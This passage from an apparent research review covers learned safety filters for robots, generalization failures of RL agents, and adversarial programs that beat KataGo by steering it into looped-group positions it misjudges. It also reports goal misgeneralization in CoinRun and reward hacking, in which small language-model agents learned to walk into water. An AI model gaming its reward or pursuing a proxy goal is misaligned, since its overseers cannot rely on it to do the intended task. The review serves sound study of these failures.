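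A second car test shows the benefit of checking steps instead of states. The unsafe area never appeared in the 1,000 training trajectories. A method that checked only whether the predicted state was familiar recognized 56% of the truly unsafe states. Checking the state and action together raised this to 87%, and UNISafe recognized 95%. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced UNISafe's rate to 43%.

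### Blocks and towers

The next test used a simulated robot arm with two cameras. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 attempts, some successful and some not. The table shows results for the same task policy with different filters over 1,000 random starting positions. An unfinished run is one that ran out of time before succeeding or failing.

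| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Standard (LatentSafe) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| SafeOnly (trained only on successful runs) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

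UNISafe prevented about a third of the failures that the standard filter allowed. It also had the most successes, even though it replaced over a third of the actions. But more runs went unfinished, and the arm still failed one time in five.

SafeOnly was trained without any examples of failure, so it could detect failures only as unfamiliar situations. It let through almost as many failures as the standard filter, which learned from recorded failures but didn't account for uncertainty. UNISafe uses both recorded failures and uncertainty.

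The filter in the last row uses a measure that doesn't separate a lack of data from ordinary randomness. Its failure rate was two percentage points lower, but with 1,000 starts that gap could easily be chance. The gap in unfinished runs is much too large to be chance, so a filter that treats every source of uncertainty as danger mostly stops the robot from working.

Like CQL, COMBO is an offline method that lowers value estimates for unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty. Seo and colleagues adapted both to learn safety values, and neither did better than the standard filter. With COMBO, the filter replaced more than half of the arm's actions, yet the arm failed as often as it did with no filter. Seo and colleagues conclude that general caution can't replace identifying which situations count as failures, though they tested only one task and one way of adapting these methods.

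UNISafe was then tested on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where the aim is to pull a block from a tower and place it on top without knocking the tower over. The training data contained 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. In one trial, an operator controlled the arm remotely. UNISafe allowed careful tilting and pulling, but intervened when the operator made erratic movements. The standard filter let some of these movements through, and the tower fell.

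For a more systematic comparison, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, with each filter controlling the final decision. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the standard filter. This is the strongest evidence that the problem and the remedy carry over to hardware, but because every replayed sequence was dangerous, the test can't measure how often UNISafe interrupts safe play.

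Seo and colleagues list several other limits. The robot must start in a familiar, safe state, with no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. The world model can be wrong even about familiar situations. And the networks that measure uncertainty are separate from the world model, so they may make similar predictions even when the world model is wrong.

### Learning safety without untried actions

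Another way to avoid relying on escapes that don't exist is to train the filter without ever evaluating an untried action. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) removes the maximum over actions from the safety Bellman equation and uses only the next state recorded in the log. With this change alone, the learned value would measure how safe the recorded behaviour was, including its mistakes. To estimate what a better policy could do, *V-OCBF* uses a training loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. With a weight of 0.9 on underestimates and 0.1 on overestimates, for example, the value moves towards the safest outcomes in the log for similar states.

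In a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, a controller that copied the recorded actions completed 49% of episodes safely. Adding the V-OCBF filter, which changes each action as little as it can, raised this to 98.3%. A second filter was trained on the predictions of a learned model, which allowed untried actions to influence the values. It kept 94.6% of episodes safe, so about three times as many episodes were unsafe as with V-OCBF (5.4% against 1.7%).

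Two offline methods that limit only average cost kept just 65% and 69% of episodes safe. But V-OCBF gives no formal guarantee with learned networks, and its results come only from simulation. It also depends on the log containing safe responses to the situations the robot will meet.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the level of disagreement that UNISafe treats as too high. This statistical method turns any model's scores into a threshold with a known error rate.

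Suppose we set aside 99 recorded trajectories that the networks didn't train on, and score each by how uncertain the networks are along it. To allow 10% false alarms, we sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The probability that it falls in the first 90 places, and so doesn't exceed the threshold, is 90%. This holds even if the uncertainty scores are inaccurate, as long as the trajectories are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the old and new ones wouldn't change their joint probability.

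The guarantee limits how often the filter raises an alarm about familiar situations, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. If the networks happened to agree on every unfamiliar step, their scores would stay low and the filter would miss all of those steps, yet the guarantee would still hold. To bound missed alarms in the same way, we would need a representative sample of the unfamiliar situations the robot will meet, which by definition the data don't contain.

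A more basic problem is that a trajectory can come from the same source as the data and still be dangerous, or come from elsewhere and be safe. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) criticizes UNISafe for this reason. UNISafe can be too cautious because it keeps the robot out of unfamiliar places even when they are harmless.

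### Adjusting the threshold during use

Huriot and colleagues instead adjust the filter while it runs. Their method, ACoFi, predicts the safety of each proposed action and compares the prediction with the value it computes after the next observation. It subtracts a margin from each new prediction, based on the size of its previous overestimates. If the adjusted prediction is too low, a fallback policy takes over.

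An adjustable error rate, α_t, determines the size of the margin. After each step, it changes by

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

where α is the target error rate, λ is a learning rate (not the price of cost used earlier), and err_t is 1 if the prediction was too high even after subtracting the margin, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α_t by 0.04 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. A lower α_t makes the margin larger. The two changes balance when one prediction in five is wrong, which is the target.

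This works even if conditions change, because it doesn't need exchangeability, but it only controls the long-run average error rate. If α_t starts at 0.2, the error rate after T steps is within 17/T of the target. That margin is 0.017 after 1,000 steps but 0.85 after 20, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about an accident in the first few seconds.

The guarantee also applies to the learned safety value, not to actual safety. ACoFi detects an error when a later value is lower than predicted. If the network and its margin function rate a whole dangerous area as safe, the later values match the predictions, so ACoFi does not detect the error.

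The tests, all in simulation, have the same limitation, because they count steps on which the learned value is below a limit, not collisions. In one test, a car with a camera had to reach goals among obstacles. Out of 1,000 steps, the learned value was below the limit on 287 without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and 20 to 54 with ACoFi, depending on the target error rate. The car reached an average of 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold, and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi. The adaptive threshold therefore made the filter safer as measured by the learned value, with at most a small further drop in goals reached, but the car reached far fewer goals with either filter than without one.

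### Dangers missing from the latent

A filter can also fail on familiar inputs if its encoder discards the information that makes an action dangerous, because the filter then can't distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies this in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block stands in a random place. The camera images show the block, but the ball's position and speed give no information about it.

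They built three filters. The first used the latent of an ordinary world model, the second used the latent of a world model also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only to predict safety. They calibrated each filter on recorded hazards, meaning actions that led to contact with a wall or the block, so that it would accept at most 2% of new hazards from the same source. Unlike Seo and colleagues' guarantee, this one limits how many hazards the filter misses, because the calibration data include examples of hazards.

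| Filter's input | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as intended. But the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, and met its target because it caught nearly all the others. A filter can satisfy this kind of average guarantee and still miss nearly all hazards of one type.

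To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder got both right in 86% of pairs. Measuring disagreement between several networks wouldn't solve this, because the two scenes have almost identical latents and networks reading them would disagree to the same extent in both.

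The missing information also makes filters block safe actions. If a filter can't distinguish a safe push from a dangerous one, it must block both to prevent the dangerous one. This explains why the filters on the two world models stopped the planner before it reached most goals. The planner reached 72% of goals both with no filter and with the filter that used the separate encoder, but 48% of episodes ended in a contact with no filter, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

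The 2% limit doesn't formally apply to these planner runs, because the calibration data came from random pushes. A planner searches for the push with the best predicted outcome, so the filter may misjudge the planner's hazardous pushes more often than it misjudges hazardous random ones.

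## How badly do trained agents fail in unfamiliar situations?

A delivery robot may train in one building and then work in another, where the stairs are in a different place and the corridors are busier. To measure how an agent copes with such changes, researchers usually stop training it, put it in a changed situation and record its score. In games and simulators, the score often falls a long way.

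A low score doesn't show which part of the agent failed, though. In DQN, the critic determines every choice. PPO, which many of these tests use, takes its actions from a separate policy network, according to *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). PPO's critic is only a baseline for training, so deleting it afterwards wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

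### New levels of the same game

An agent that always plays the same levels can do well by memorizing them. In CoinRun, a simple game for detecting this, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, on different numbers of levels. The training and test levels came from the same generator, so the change was mild. Even so, the agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and the gap between training and test scores was still noticeable with 16,000.

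*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, which extends the idea to 16 games. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, or on 500 hard levels for 200 million, and then plays levels from the full range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that PPO does significantly worse on the test levels in all 16 games. One reason may be that 200 or 500 training levels are far too few, since overfitting in CoinRun began to ease only at 4,000.

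Newer training methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 50 million steps on 500 levels of eight hard Procgen games. Their method trains two agents together, each with an encoder that turns the screen into a list of features and a policy that chooses actions based on those features. The two encoders produce slightly different features for the same screen. Each agent learns to make the same choices from either set of features, while changing the encoders so that the other agent's choices vary. This discourages both agents from relying on irrelevant details such as the background.

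The average test score was 2.9 for ordinary PPO and 5.5 with this method. Most of the gain came from a few games. The score rose from 0.5 to about 8 in Bigfish and from 1.0 to about 8 in Fruitbot, but it hardly changed in Dodgeball and fell slightly in Caveflyer. These figures are averages over all of training, so they include scores from early in training as well as from finished agents. The method also improved scores on the training levels, so some of the gain came from better learning in general. Each encoder also learns from both agents' experience, so it may have had more data.

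Xie and Zhang also prove a lower limit on an agent's expected return over all levels:

return on all levels ≥ return on training levels − 2r_max(1 − M)/(1 − γ)

where r_max is the largest reward and M is the probability that a randomly chosen level is one of the training levels. Their discount factor is 0.999. If the largest reward is 10 and the training set covers 99% of all levels, the formula subtracts 2 × 10 × 0.01/0.001 = 200. The coin in CoinRun is worth only 10, so the limit guarantees nothing there, and a real training set covers far less than 99%.

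Offline learners face a harder version of the task because they can't practise even on the training levels. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) gave several methods a million steps per game, recorded from expert, half-trained and random players on 200 levels. Their own method, IMAC, trains a world model on the recordings and then trains an agent inside it, starting most often from the points where the agent has the most to learn. The table gives average scores on new levels over three runs, and the last column averages all seven games in the study.

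| Method | CoinRun | Jumper | Heist | Miner | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| CQL | 5.1 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| IQL | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| BCQ | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| IMAC | 6.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

IMAC had the best score in every game. But its CoinRun score on new levels was 6.2, and the coin is worth 10, so it reached the coin in only about 62% of them.

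CQL, IQL and BCQ all train critics, and all three did worse than copying the recorded actions. The comparison doesn't include scores on the training levels, so we can't tell whether their critics misjudged the new levels or the methods failed to learn the games in the first place. IMAC trains a critic too, so having one doesn't rule out a good result. The IMAC scores can't be compared with Xie and Zhang's, because the two studies used different numbers of levels and only one allowed practice.

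### Moved hazards and altered states

Failing a new level in Procgen only lowers the agent's score, but in one task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a small change in layout can be fatal. The agent has to cross a lake of lava on a bridge to reach a goal. It trains on a single layout, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. An agent that has memorized its route walks into the lava.

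An agent can pass the test by checking where the lava is, or by learning a route that stays as far from it as possible. Ordinary training doesn't reward either strategy. If the route beside the lava takes 10 steps and a safer one takes 12, the shorter route earns more reward in every training episode, because the lava never moves during training. The paper describes deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time as insensitive to risk and usually poor at coping with such changes between training and testing.

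Recent systems can do well on this task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models scored well below zero before any training on the task. Their scores rose steadily with reinforcement learning, and validation scores stayed close to training scores, both in smaller models and in those with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but a shift of one cell is a small change, and a system that copes with it may still fail when a hazard looks different or appears somewhere new.

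An average score can hide how dangerous the failures are. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses 5-by-5 grids, each with one goal worth 1 and one lava cell worth −1. An episode that runs for 50 steps without reaching either scores 0. Suppose one agent reaches the goal in 60% of new grids and runs out of time in the rest, while another reaches the goal in 80% and the lava in 20%. Both average 0.6, but only the second walks into lava. The paper therefore counts catastrophes separately and treats running out of time as an acceptable failure. Most of the studies in this section don't make that distinction.

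In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty and colleagues (2018) studied smaller changes in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player traces lines on a grid while avoiding enemies. They started trained agents from positions that can occur in the game but that the agents wouldn't normally reach. They created these positions by letting a human or a different agent play the opening, or by making the agent take a few actions that its policy wouldn't choose.

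They also edited the game to create positions that normal play could never produce, and trained new agents on each edited version to see how well an agent could do there with practice. The original agents made poor decisions in states only slightly different from familiar ones, even though nobody had searched for states that would make them fail. An opponent that searches for such states can find worse failures.

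### New combinations of familiar objects

In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained agents can handle cars and bicycles together after encountering them only separately, as human drivers usually can. The agent drove a car around a simulated roundabout with four other vehicles. These were either all cars or all bicycles during training, and a mixture of the two in the test.

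Better exploration can't prepare an agent for this test, because the training simulator never produces mixed traffic, whatever actions the agent tries. The agent has to apply what it learned about each kind of vehicle to traffic that contains both.

Duan and colleagues compared PPO with behaviour cloning, in which a network copies recorded actions without learning values. They also tested a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a plausible sequence of future states and actions. The diffusion model received a description of which vehicles were present and was trained only on successful runs by PPO agents. The table gives average results in mixed traffic over three runs.

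| Method | Crashes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 37.7 | 7.5 |
| Behaviour cloning, larger network | 37.3 | 7.7 |
| Diffusion model | 20.0 | 8.8 |

The larger cloning network was about the same size as the diffusion model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The diffusion model had nearly half as many crashes as PPO, even though it had learned from a narrower range of situations.

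A second experiment used battles from the game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The researchers used MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, to train some agents on teams with only one type of unit and others on mixed teams. The table gives their success rates.

| Team size | Trained and tested on one type | Trained on one type, tested on mixed teams | Trained and tested on mixed teams |
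|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 44% | 62% |
| 3 | 63% | 42% | 58% |
| 5 | 58% | 26% | 64% |

Agents that had trained on mixed teams did about as well as agents that trained and fought in teams of one type (last column), so the failures can't be explained simply by mixed teams being harder. In battles with five units a side, unfamiliar combinations cut the success rate by more than half. Performance fell by 20 percentage points for teams of two, about the same as for teams of three, although Duan and colleagues write that the fall for teams of two wasn't drastic.

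Replacing one of the five agents with a diffusion model raised the success rate on unfamiliar mixed teams from 26% to 32%. This difference could be due to chance, since there were three runs and the standard errors were 4 to 5 points. The improvement for teams of three, from 42% to 49%, is somewhat clearer.

### A case where reinforcement learning generalizes better

Despite these failures, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning generalized better than other ways of training in a simulated robot arm. The study used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement. The task was to pick up an object and put it on a plate or another receptacle.

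One version of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner. Performance stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, in tests of up to 64,000. The other version started from 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, receiving a small reward for holding the correct object and a larger one for placing it. Both versions trained with 16 objects and 16 table surfaces.

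The table gives average success rates over three runs. The last two columns show how far each version's success rate fell below its rate under training conditions.

| Change in the test | Supervised | PPO | Supervised, relative drop | PPO, relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 94% | – | – |
| New table surface | 72% | 84% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong texture over objects and arm | 56% | 63% | 29% | 33% |
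| Strong texture over the whole image | 51% | 67% | 35% | 29% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67% | 89% | 14% | 5% |
| New receptacle | 62% | 75% | 21% | 20% |
| New object | 45% | 71% | 42% | 24% |
| New positions on the table | 57% | 81% | 27% | 14% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 34% | 80% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moves during the task | 29% | 75% | 63% | 21% |

PPO had the higher success rate in every test, but it also did under training conditions, so the relative drops are a better measure of generalization. The drops were similar for visual changes, but PPO's were smaller for new objects and much smaller when positions changed.

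Liu and colleagues suggest that practice exposed the arm to a wider range of situations. With PPO, the arm moved through more of the workspace, held its gripper at more angles, and learned to try again after a failed grasp. The planner's demonstrations probably contained no failed grasps, so the supervised version often carried on as if it had picked the object up. Practice didn't add comparable variety to the camera images, which would explain why PPO had little advantage there.

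If this explanation is right, the advantage comes more from the data than from the use of rewards. Demonstrations that included mistakes and recoveries might have closed much of the gap, but the study didn't test this. It also covered only one kind of task, in simulation. Even the PPO version failed in a quarter of attempts when the object moved, compared with 6% under training conditions.

### Skilled behaviour with the wrong goal

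Some agents fail a test without making obvious mistakes. In the ordinary version of the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to collect the coin or to run to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) separated the two goals by moving the coin to random places in the test. Agents then often ran past the coin to the end of the level, while still avoiding obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

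An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path. To allow for this, Di Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may have had a weak tendency to go for it.

The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar result for an agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Most of the trained agent's success was luck rather than partial understanding of the task, and the small difference could mean that it was better at staying alive.

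The 100,000 training levels were also far more than the 16,000 at which Cobbe and colleagues still found some overfitting. The 100,000 levels varied in layout, but all had the coin at the end, so more levels of this kind couldn't have taught the agent which goal was right.

A small amount of the right variety in training can make agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal. Di Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. To add the right variety, designers have to notice that two goals coincide in training, which is easy with a coin and a wall but much harder in a task with thousands of regularities.

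### Was the critic at fault?

Suppose the delivery robot starts work in a new building and drives down a staircase. Its critic may have assigned too high a value to the top of the stairs, and the robot acted on that estimate. Or its policy network may have responded to an unfamiliar image by driving forward, without using a critic. Or the robot may have learned to follow people, because in the first building they usually led it to a customer, and followed someone downstairs. More cautious value estimates would prevent the accident only if the robot uses those estimates to choose its actions.

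Duan and colleagues attribute the failures in mixed traffic to unreliable value predictions. They argue that these also affect methods such as PPO, because PPO uses value predictions to update its actor. But PPO's actor had never trained on mixed traffic and didn't change during the test, so wrong value estimates for mixed traffic could not have influenced it. Errors on the training states could have harmed the actor earlier, but those are errors on familiar inputs. The behaviour-cloning network, which had no critic, also crashed about as often as PPO. This evidence suggests that the policy itself was brittle. The same explanation applies to the StarCraft agents and to PPO's results on Procgen.

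Agents can learn fatal behaviour even without a critic. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* also tested a gridworld with an island surrounded by water. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal or enters the water. The training method, GRPO, compares the returns of a group of attempts instead of using a value network. The smaller models learned to head for the water. An attempt that ends in the water after 5 steps loses 5 points for its steps, while one that wanders for 100 steps without finding the goal loses 100, so training favours the first. The models learned this because they rarely found the goal and the step penalties made a quick death better than a long search, not because they overestimated anything. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but others did not.

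When a deep Q-network like those Witty and colleagues tested makes a poor choice, it has ranked the actions wrongly. But it may have underestimated the good action, so a poor choice doesn't prove overestimation.

Researchers can establish overestimation only by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns that follow. The robot study and the two Procgen papers from 2025 report only success rates or scores. Duan and colleagues made this comparison for CQL in the roundabout, plotting its average Q-values in familiar and mixed traffic alongside the actual returns in mixed traffic, for successful and failed episodes. The critic gave similar values to familiar and unfamiliar combinations.

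Comparing a critic's estimates with returns separately for failed and successful episodes can be misleading. Suppose a critic predicts 7 for every episode, and half the episodes end in a crash with a return of 4 while the others return 10. The critic is right on average, yet it appears to overestimate by 3 in every failed episode and underestimate by 3 in every successful one. A fair test compares the estimate with the average return over all episodes from similar starting points.

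The similarity between the two sets of estimates is stronger evidence. If CQL earns less in mixed traffic than in familiar traffic, estimates that were accurate for familiar traffic must be too high for mixed traffic. This resembles the drift towards an average that Kang and colleagues found in supervised networks. CQL's caution about unrecorded actions doesn't necessarily extend to unfamiliar states. This result comes from one algorithm in one simulated task, so we can't tell from it how common such errors are.

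An agent that learns the wrong goal can also learn wrong value estimates. After training on ordinary CoinRun levels, a critic could give a value near 10 to any position beside the final wall, because the coin was always there. If the coin is elsewhere, the agent may run to the wall and get nothing, which would make the estimate almost 10 too high. The wall is familiar, and several critics trained on the same levels would probably give similar values there, so a method that relies on detecting unfamiliar inputs or differences between critics could easily miss this error.

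## Can an opponent find the positions a value network misjudges?

An opponent in a game can deliberately look for an agent's weaknesses, whereas new levels and moved objects change the agent's surroundings without regard to them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to play against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo plays far better than any human, but their program beat it in almost every game by steering it into positions that it misjudged.

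### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the probability of winning from the current position. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and training moves the value head's estimates towards the final result of each game. This is Monte Carlo estimation, so the runaway growth of bootstrapped estimates can't explain the value head's errors.

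Before each move, KataGo also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The number of visits measures how much it searches. On each visit, the search walks down the tree from the current position. At KataGo's turns, it follows the move with the highest

average value + αp√(N − 1)/(1 + n)

where N is the number of positions examined so far from this point on, n is the number examined after the move in question, p is the policy head's probability for that move, and α is a constant. At the opponent's turns, it subtracts the second term and follows the lowest total. The average covers all the value estimates in the tree after that move, with the actual result in place of an estimate where the game has ended. KataGo then tends to play the move it has examined most.

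The search can correct the value head by looking ahead to positions that the network judges more accurately. But the network also guides the search. For example, with α = 1 and N = 101, an unvisited move with p = 0.01 gets a bonus of only 0.1, the same as a move with p = 0.5 that already has 49 visits. Averaging can also hide accurate low values. If the tree after a move contains 900 positions wrongly valued at 0.99 and 100 correctly valued at 0.01, the average is 0.89, so the move still looks good.

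### Groups that close on themselves

The attack that works best against KataGo uses a group that forms a large closed loop around other stones. In a comment on the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator David Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of natural games contain a large loop that isn't already safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

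Self-play makes the shortage worse because both players use the same network. If the network overrates a looped group, the side that owns the group doesn't defend it, and the other side has little reason to attack it. The games then rarely contain the capture that would correct the estimate.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues' program, the adversary, could play legal moves and query KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't read the network's weights. Those weights stayed fixed, so KataGo couldn't learn from the games it lost.

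The training method resembled KataGo's own, except that the adversary played against KataGo and learned only from its own turns. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies in its tree search by sampling from KataGo's policy head. It began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then later versions, and then versions that searched more.

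The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed too early and lost. After KataGo's final move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The network also predicted that KataGo would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by about 86.

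A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and got an adversary that attacks loops. The table gives its results against KataGo without the patch, with the adversary using 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
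|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo chooses moves using only its policy head, so the first row shows a fault in the policy. At this setting it plays at about the level of a weak professional. In the other rows, value estimates also guide the choice of move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

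### Certain of winning until the capture

The adversary first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a loop. The adversary gradually encloses the loop from outside and captures it. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the loop until move 189, and even a player with a few months' experience might have found the right move.

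For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%. The estimate then dropped sharply, often only one move before the capture. In some games it fluctuated widely before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

A high estimate early in the game may be correct in one sense, because KataGo would still win with correct play until its decisive mistake. A position's value depends on how both sides play from then on. High estimates after that mistake are stronger evidence of misjudgment, because no defence exists by then. The project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo as remaining confident many moves after the loss is irreversible.

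### How such a weak player can win

The adversary is a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

The adversary can still beat KataGo because it doesn't need to play well in most of the game. It gives away much of the board, then captures one group so large that the score reverses. Most human players would defend that group, and the adversary has few other ways to win. Its training rewarded it only for beating KataGo, so it didn't directly reward skills that matter only against other players. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

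The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should win almost none of those games. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

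Humans did better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. According to *Human games*, a page of his records, he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also beat both programs at 100,000 visits.

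### Why search helps only partly

To measure the effect of search, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo lost and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten. With 50,000 visits it ranked a correct move first in five, and with 500,000 in eight. Since the positions were fixed, this improvement can't come merely from avoiding loops.

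Search corrects the error once it reaches positions where the capture is obvious. But the number of continuations grows exponentially with the distance to the capture. If five moves are worth considering at each turn, there are 15,625 sequences of six moves and 390,625 of eight. The adversary apparently learned to set traps further ahead of the capture. The decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games against a lower-search KataGo, and 8.4 moves before it in games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits.

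KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million. Unlimited search would find the right move, but no practical amount of search guarantees it.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, David Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and the new adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits.

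Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Hand-made positions.** KataGo's developers kept adding loop positions to its training. The network from December 2023 never lost to the original adversary.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** For nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the result. The final network lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained on.
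- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. The researchers trained a vision transformer instead, which can combine information from distant points directly. It lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits.

The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended network. The last column compares each adversary's training compute with its victim's.

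| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same network | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same network | Loop | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Loop | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same network | Loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
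| Same network | Same adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same network | Loop, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure for compute is high because its own training was short and the adversary's total includes its earlier training against KataGo.

In the gift attack, which doesn't depend on a loop, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The network even receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

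Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if nobody with ordinary skill could take over at any point and reliably do substantially better. None of the defended networks meets this standard, since an amateur can easily avoid the networks' losing moves.

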